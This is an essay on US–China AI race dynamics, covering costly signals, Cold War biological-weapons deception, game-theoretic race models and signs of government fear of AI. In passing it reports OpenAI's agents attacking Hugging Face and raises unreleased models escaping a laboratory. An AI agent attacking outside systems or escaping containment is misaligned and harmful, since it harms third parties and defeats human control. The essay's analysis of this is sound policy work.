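The institute applied the same suspicion to warnings about AI. On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion at the Capitol on the existential threat of AI. Two of the four speakers were Chinese: Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who also advises China's State Council. The institute called the event the culmination of an influence campaign. Listeners have good reason to consider Xue's government post, but he spoke in public under his own name, so his appearance was not covert. If Americans treat such appearances as foreign interference, Chinese scientists lose one of their few ways to warn an American audience openly.

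Suspicion of foreign influence can make a warning less persuasive even when the suspicion is wrong. In an example with invented numbers, a senator thinks there is a 20% chance that some AI danger is real. Scientists would warn of it 80% of the time if it is real and 20% of the time if it is not, so a warning should raise the senator's estimate to 50%. If the senator believes that half of the possible sources are foreign agents, who would warn 80% of the time whether or not the danger is real, the same warning raises the estimate only to 29%.

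The charge had political consequences. In early June Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked the FBI and two of Trump's advisers to brief lawmakers on foreign influence in the debate. X's announcement in August had 3.2 million views within days, which means that far more people read about the fake accounts than had ever read their posts. On 31 August Trump wrote that China "could not be happier" with the movement against data centres, according to The Western Journal's *X Caught a 200K-Account Chinese Bot Farm Pushing Panic* (2026). That may well be true, but it would not show that China caused the movement.

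DiResta thinks platforms should remove fake accounts even when nobody reads them, but she warns against citing such accounts to dismiss genuine opposition. She compares such dismissals to the way some on the American left blamed "Russian bots" after the 2016 election. Publishing an operation's reach along with its existence, as OpenAI did and X did not, would reduce this problem.

### The renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

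A government can also deceive another government directly, for example through a double agent, a spy who secretly works for the country he pretends to betray. The receiving government thinks it has stolen the information, so it treats the planted message as an index and may trust it more than anything the other state says in public. The history of biological weapons shows how such deception could undermine a costly signal that was true.

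On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence, whatever other countries did. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living organisms make. Over the next few years the Army destroyed its stocks, and part of Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of the programme since the Second World War, became a cancer laboratory.

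Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was real, but the United States gave up little military capability. It could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons would be reliable in battle. They also saw little sense in developing a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy.

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. It then secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation it founded in the early 1970s. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying.

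Soviet officials had several reasons, apart from any deception, to doubt that the United States had ended its biological weapons programme. A laboratory for growing dangerous bacteria can fit inside an ordinary building, so closing the known sites did not show that no others existed. Vaccine research, which Nixon allowed, can look much like weapons research. Soviet officials were also hiding a programme of their own, which made it easy for them to imagine an American one. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, which was far too little for a war but still breached Nixon's order.

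Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and historian of the Cold War, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to persuade Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. If so, the United States was undermining the signal it had sent by publicly giving up these weapons.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Soviet analyst in 1969 thought there was a 30% chance that the United States would really disarm. The analyst expected the United States to close its known facilities 90% of the time if it was sincere and 30% of the time if it planned to hide its programme. Seeing the closures should raise the analyst's estimate to 56%. A spy then reports a secret programme. If the analyst expects such a report 30% of the time when a secret programme exists and 5% of the time when none does,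 the estimate falls to 18%, which is lower than before the closures.

### Did the disinformation affect the Soviet programme?

Another case makes Garthoff's claim more plausible. From 1959 the FBI ran an Army sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, as a double agent against Soviet military intelligence. *Cassidy's Run* (2000), by the journalist David Wise, describes how Cassidy passed on false information about American work on nerve gas. Washington therefore did run deceptions about forbidden or frightening weapons. But nerve gas is a chemical weapon, and the evidence for the biological deception is thinner, with public accounts leaving its exact timing and content unclear. The timing matters because a false report that ended before November 1969 would have contradicted Nixon less than one that continued afterwards.

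It is harder still to show that the false reports changed Soviet policy. Historians have not produced a Soviet document in which leaders cite the reports as a reason to expand the programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, traces Soviet work on biological weapons back to the 1920s. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biochemist, urged the government to use new molecular biology techniques for weapons. His arguments would have appealed to the military whatever it believed about the Americans.

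Believing Nixon would not necessarily have led the Soviet Union to stop, either. Soviet leaders who were sure the Americans had disarmed could have seen a chance to be the only superpower with biological weapons. Suppose they would have expanded the programme 80% of the time if they thought the United States was cheating and 60% of the time if they thought it was honest. The fall from 56% to 18% in the analyst's estimate that the United States was honest would then raise the chance of an expansion only from 69% to 76%.

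The disinformation probably strengthened existing disbelief and may have helped officials who wanted a larger programme, but the evidence does not support the claim that it caused the Soviet expansion. Even on the most lenient reading, the deception worked against a policy that the president had publicly announced.

Alibek continued to believe that the United States had a biological weapons programme until December 1991, when he visited former weapons sites there with a Soviet delegation and saw that the Americans had abandoned or converted them. By his account, other members of the delegation still wanted to report that the programme existed.

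### Why later signals have to cost more

An exposed deception makes unrelated messages less credible too, because it lowers the rival's initial belief that the sender is honest. Suppose the rival has checked ten earlier messages and thinks five were honest. It might start with a 50% belief that the next one is sincere. If it then discovers that three of those five were also false, it should start at 20%.

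The sender can make up for this only with a more expensive signal. The table shows how much the signal must cost to make the rival 70% sure. It uses the earlier sunk-cost example, in which deception is worth between 0 and 10 to an insincere state and a sincere state will pay up to 10.

| Rival's starting belief that the sender is sincere | Cost of a signal that makes the rival 70% sure |
|---|---|
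| 70% | 0 |
| 50% | 5.7 |
| 30% | 8.2 |
| 20% | 8.9 |
| 10% | 9.5 |

The cost rises fastest at the top of the table, so a government that others still trust has the most to lose from its first exposed lie. Further down, each new exposure adds less to the cost but brings the sender closer to the point where the cost exceeds the value of being believed. A sincere state that values being believed at only 9 cannot make the rival 70% sure once the rival's starting belief falls below about 19%. It will then stop sending costly signals, and the rival may take its silence as further proof of bad faith. The Pentagon gave up its plan to fake a missile-defence hit partly because it feared this kind of general doubt.

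A careful observer would not distrust every message equally. A false report from a military spy in the 1960s is weak evidence of whether an American laboratory is honest about its safety tests today. But governments often treat a foreign country as a single sender, as Chinese officers did when they took AlphaGo for a sign of state power. Some deceptions also involved subjects close to AI risk. In 2024 Reuters revealed that the American military had used fake social media accounts in the Philippines during the COVID-19 pandemic to spread distrust of Chinese vaccines. A Chinese official who remembers this has a specific reason to doubt an American warning about a shared danger.

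Governments that want a signal to work should therefore check what their own intelligence services are telling the rival. If Washington cancelled its autonomous drones to reassure Beijing while a double agent reported that a secret replacement was under way, Chinese officials would probably believe the agent. The diplomats who arranged the cancellation might never find out why it had failed to reassure Beijing.

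## Signs that a rival's estimate has changed, and whether the change slows a race

Even if an American warning convinces Beijing that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, Beijing may still decide to race, because its decision also depends on how much safer the world would be if China held back.

### When a persuaded government stops

In an example with invented numbers, a government expects to gain 50 by racing and would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. If it thinks its rival will build the dangerous system anyway, restraint would give up the 50 without lowering the chance of catastrophe, so it races. It would race even if the loss were a million. But if restraint lowered the chance of catastrophe by 6 percentage points, the government would avoid an expected loss of 60, which is more than 50, so it would stop.

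Let G be the gain from racing, C the cost of a catastrophe, and d the amount by which restraint lowers its chance. The government stops if

d × C > G

Here the government holds back only if d is more than 5 percentage points. The size of d depends largely on what the government expects its rival to do. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if either country races and zero if both hold back. A government that is 60% sure its rival would hold back too can lower the chance by 6 points by holding back, so it does. One that is only 40% sure can lower it by only 4 points, so it races, even though it believes the danger from racing is just as great.

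If a new warning convinced the second government that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 2,000, those 4 points would be worth 80 and the government would stop too. A warning can therefore make up for some distrust, but it has no effect on a government that is certain its rival will go ahead.

### Tan's suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses a race in which restraint achieves nothing. Two states are trying to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. The first to deploy it is the leader and the other is the follower. Deployment costs the leader I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise disaster costs each state D. The expected payoffs are:

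Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The follower suffers the disaster too, so (1 − π)D appears in both lines and cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead once the prize exceeds the preemption threshold:

Preemption threshold = I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π]

The cost of disaster does not appear in this formula. It does appear in the survival threshold, the value of the prize above which the leader expects to gain anything by deploying:

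Survival threshold = [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ [(1 − S)π]

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". In that range, a state expects to lose by deploying AGI but deploys it anyway, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first.

The table shows the thresholds for three sizes of disaster, assuming that deployment costs 8, the system is 80% likely to be safe, and the winner takes the whole prize.

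| Cost of disaster to each state | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 35 |
| 200 | 10 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 260 |

If the prize is worth 20 and a disaster means a loss of 100, the leader expects to lose 12 and the follower 20, so each state would rather lead. Persuading both governments that disaster would be ten times worse does not delay deployment. It only widens the range of prizes for which they deploy at an expected loss.

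Tan likewise expects little change from "warning shots", limited disasters that might frighten governments into cooperating, unless they lead to rules that alter the payoffs.

A warning can even speed up a state that thinks its own safeguards are better than its rival's. Such a state has an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the saviour premium: the harm from a disaster, D, multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe. Suppose the state's own system would be safe 80% of the time and its rival's only 75%. If D is 100, the premium is 5 and the preemption threshold falls from 10 to 3.75. If D is 200, the premium is 10 and the state will deploy first even if the prize is worth nothing.

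American AI accidents could raise Chinese officials' estimate of the risk without slowing the race. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, those officials received evidence that AI is dangerous, but also that American laboratories are careless. An official who drew both conclusions might want China to build advanced AI before the United States does.

### What Tan's result depends on

Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, that a disaster would harm both states, whichever one causes it, and that the race has already begun. His most important assumption is that if one state waits, its rival will deploy at once with the same chance of disaster, so waiting never prevents a disaster. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

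A real government would rarely be certain that its rival was about to deploy. Let q be the chance that the rival deploys if this government waits. If the winner takes everything, the threshold becomes

[I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D] ÷ π

If the loss from disaster is 100, the threshold is 10 when q is 100%, as in Tan's model, 22.5 when q is 50%, and 35 when q is zero. The size of the loss therefore matters again as soon as there is some chance that the rival would also wait. This calculation leaves out the safety research that both states could do in the extra time.

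Tan discusses a more hopeful 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, published by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. In their model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. They let states choose before the race begins, whereas Tan starts with a rival already speeding up. The United States and China are racing now, as Tan assumes, but neither can be sure the other will deploy a dangerous system at the first opportunity. His model is therefore best treated as the extreme case.

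### Changing the payoffs

Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. One is to require a state to post a deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. The other is to require the winner to share the prize with the follower. In the example with a disaster cost of 100, it would take a deposit of 200 or a follower's share of about 42% to raise the preemption threshold to 60, the point at which deployment is worthwhile for the two countries together. Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller one would still help.

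In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) objects that such remedies need an authority able to compel the competitors, and none exists. He proposes a voluntary matchmaker that helps laboratories find partners for sharing computing power, data and some discoveries. Cooperation would speed up their work, so the matchmaker would charge a fee equal to the extra damage expected from the faster work and spend it on safety research. As AGI became safer, the survival threshold would fall until it met the preemption threshold.

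Kapelko finds that the suicide region disappears once

(1 − π)D ≤ IS ÷ (1 − 2S)

If the follower gets 20% of the prize and the deployment cost is 8, AGI would have to be at least 97.3% likely to be safe with a disaster cost of 100, and at least 99.7% likely with a disaster cost of 1,000. If the follower gets nothing, the region lasts as long as any risk remains.

The scheme also fails if too much of the safety research makes AI more powerful, and Kapelko shows that a larger matchmaker would not fix this. American and Chinese laboratories would have particular trouble using the scheme, because sharing advanced computing power would conflict with American chip controls. It might work better among companies in one country.

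### Knowing how close the rival is

A government's decision to race also depends on how far ahead or behind it thinks it is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied this in a model where each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0, which makes disaster certain, to 1, which rules it out. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The model also includes enmity between teams, which runs from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

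The table applies their formulas to two teams. Capability varies at random between 0 and the figure in the second column, so a higher figure means skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
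| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes risks and a strong one is careful. A weak team can win only if the other is also weak, which becomes rare as the range of capability widens. When each team knows both capabilities, even a strong leader takes risks if its rival is close behind. Knowing the rival's capability therefore usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when enmity is moderate and capability matters little.

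*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model. "Decisiveness" is its term for how reliably a small lead produces victory. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 65% if it is 6, and 95% if it is 30. In the paper's main example, where enmity is 0.9, knowing the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous when decisiveness is above 6 and safer when it is below. If luck plays no part, a leading state with an advantage of 0.9 takes every precaution, while one with an advantage of 0.09 accepts a 90% chance of disaster.

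Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster as well as the winner's, as they could in AI. States then take fewer precautions, because each bears the whole burden of its own caution while its rival shares the benefit.

Two Cold War races illustrate the model. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping that Washington would give up the race. Without proof either way, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. In the space race, by contrast, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. The United States hurried to catch up and launched its own satellite four months later.

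The missile case fits the model only up to 1961. By the paper's own figures, the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that it was well ahead. Under the model, a clear lead should have led it to slow down. The armed forces, Congress and the manufacturers presumably had other reasons to continue.

Tan expects monitoring to have a similar double effect. It calms a state whose rival is years from deploying AGI, but may cause a last-minute sprint if it shows that the rival is nearly ready. Showing a rival one's best model is most dangerous when the race is close and highly decisive. American models are only months ahead of Chinese ones, and Trump described a highly decisive race when he said that "whoever wins SI wins." A government that wants to warn its rival would therefore do better to share evidence of how AI systems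 fail than of how close it is to the next breakthrough.

Restraint is sometimes possible even when the gap between rivals is small. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind does not use a risky technology before it catches up. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, describes a bargain in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each state gains by keeping the bargain, so no outside enforcement is needed.

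### What racing and talking reveal

A frightened government may have good reason to race, so continued racing does not prove that it is unafraid. After the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy reportedly estimated that the chance of nuclear war had been one in three or higher. In August 1963 he and Khrushchev agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But both countries kept building missiles and testing bombs underground. An observer who looked only at the missiles would have missed how much the crisis had frightened the two leaders.

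The reverse mistake is to treat racing as evidence of fear. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But the Manhattan Project continued after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left for that reason. By then the United States had other reasons to finish the bomb, including the war with Japan.

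As an example with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks it 30% likely that a government seriously fears AI. If governments that seriously fear AI keep racing 80% of the time and other governments do so 95% of the time, continued racing should lower the observer's estimate only to 27%.

Precautions that hardly slow a government down are more informative. Suppose building an isolated network for testing AI agents uses 2 units of resources and lowers the chance of losing 1,000 units in a catastrophe by half a percentage point. The network then prevents an expected loss of 5 units, whatever the rival does, so a frightened government should build it even if it intends to win the race. A government that refuses protection requiring so few resources probably does not believe in the danger or does not think the protection works.

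### Ranking the signs

The table ranks five possible signs by how much more common they are among frightened governments than unafraid ones. The percentages are invented, and the last two columns again start from an estimate of 30%.

| Sign | Frightened governments that show it | Unafraid governments that show it | Estimate if it appears | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches about the danger | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |
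| A safety institute | 80% | 50% | 41% | 15% |
| Binding domestic rules | 60% | 25% | 51% | 19% |
| Forgone deployments | 30% | 6% | 68% | 24% |
| Inspection by the rival | 10% | 1% | 81% | 28% |

A speech about the danger of AI is weak evidence that a government fears it, because nearly any government might give one. A government that never mentions the danger, however, probably does not fear it. Accepting inspections would be strong evidence of fear, but a refusal is only weak evidence that a government is unafraid, because most governments that fear AI would also refuse.

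Safety institutes cost more than speeches, but a government may also want one to attract foreign partners and influence technical standards. An institute is better evidence that the government's estimate of AI risk has changed if it can delay the country's own best model. Binding rules impose costs on industry, but a government may want them for censorship or consumer protection. The most informative rules cover dangers that hardly affect voters until something goes wrong, such as unreleased models escaping from a laboratory.

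A government that forgoes a deployment gives up something it could have used. As with the cancelled drones, the evidence is strongest if the system works and the government is not short of money.

Inspection by a rival comes last in the table because it exposes secrets to the state most likely to exploit them. Finke argues that belief in an unacceptable nuclear danger led states to accept international inspections that they might otherwise have thought too expensive or intrusive. But the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. Even though they had just come close to nuclear war, Moscow and Washington could not agree on inspections in the test ban talks of 1962 and 1963. Moscow offered no more than three a year on its territory, Washington wanted at least seven, and they settled on a ban that needed none.

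These signs show how frightened a government is now, but not whether its estimate has changed. To detect a change, an observer has to compare the government's conduct before and after the event that supposedly caused it.

### The United States and China in late 2026

| Sign | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | Trump favours minimal safeguards but also wants to win the race | Xi wants AI to stay under human control |
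| Institutes | A federal centre tests American and Chinese models | A national association leaves testing to its members |
| Binding rules | Mostly state laws | National rules, mainly for services offered to the public |
| Forgone deployments | Companies have delayed or restricted some models | No clear case for safety reasons |
| Inspection by the rival | None | None |

Trump's language has shifted. In September, according to The Straits Times, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After the Shenzhen meeting, he told NBC that he and Xi were both very concerned about the technology and thought at least minimal safeguards would be good. When the interviewer asked what those safeguards would be, Trump said the two leaders had not gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*,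 a Romanian report of the interview. Based on the table's figures, such remarks should raise an observer's estimate only from 30% to 34%.

American law gives little sign that Washington has become more afraid of AI. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That September California passed a law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. But that law reflects the beliefs of California's legislators, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order to challenge state AI laws in court.

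Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos Preview to the public and OpenAI's delay of Astra are stronger evidence, but only of what the companies believed. Meanwhile, the administration planned a new command for autonomous warfare. As far as is publicly known, it has not given up any military use of AI out of fear of losing control of the technology.

China has more national rules. Since August 2023, companies whose public AI services could influence opinion have had to submit them for a security assessment and register their algorithms. But the rules exempt models not offered to the public in China, so they don't cover an unreleased model that escapes. They are good evidence that Beijing worries about what chatbots tell people, but weak evidence that it fears losing control of AI. The May 2026 guidelines on mistakes by AI agents are more relevant to loss of control.

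Much of this Chinese concern also predates the events of 2026, as the safety framework of September 2024 shows. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen are consistent with what Beijing was already saying, so they do not show that Amodei's essay or the accidents at American companies changed its estimate. The warning about recursive self-improvement in the September 2026 framework is a more likely sign of a change, because it was new. But the framework came out only two days after the essay, and officials had probably drafted the warning before the essay appeared.

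ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces texts in which the U.S. and Chinese governments both describe their new dialogue as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". Governments with very different estimates of the danger could agree to that.

On this evidence, both governments probably take the shared danger somewhat seriously, but neither has shown that it fears it enough to give up a military advantage. China's fear of American capability has clearly grown since Mythos, but this fear may encourage it to race. Washington's estimate of the shared danger may have risen slightly in the autumn of 2026, although Trump could also have been trying to please Xi or answer critics at home.

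The public record does not show how either government thinks the other would respond to its restraint, which determined the outcome in the opening example. Neither has publicly offered to limit its training runs if the other did the same. Such an offer would suggest that the government making it feared the danger and thought its rival might hold back too, especially if the offer included a way to verify compliance. Without one, an observer cannot tell whether Washington and Beijing keep racing because they doubt the danger or because neither trusts the other to hold back.
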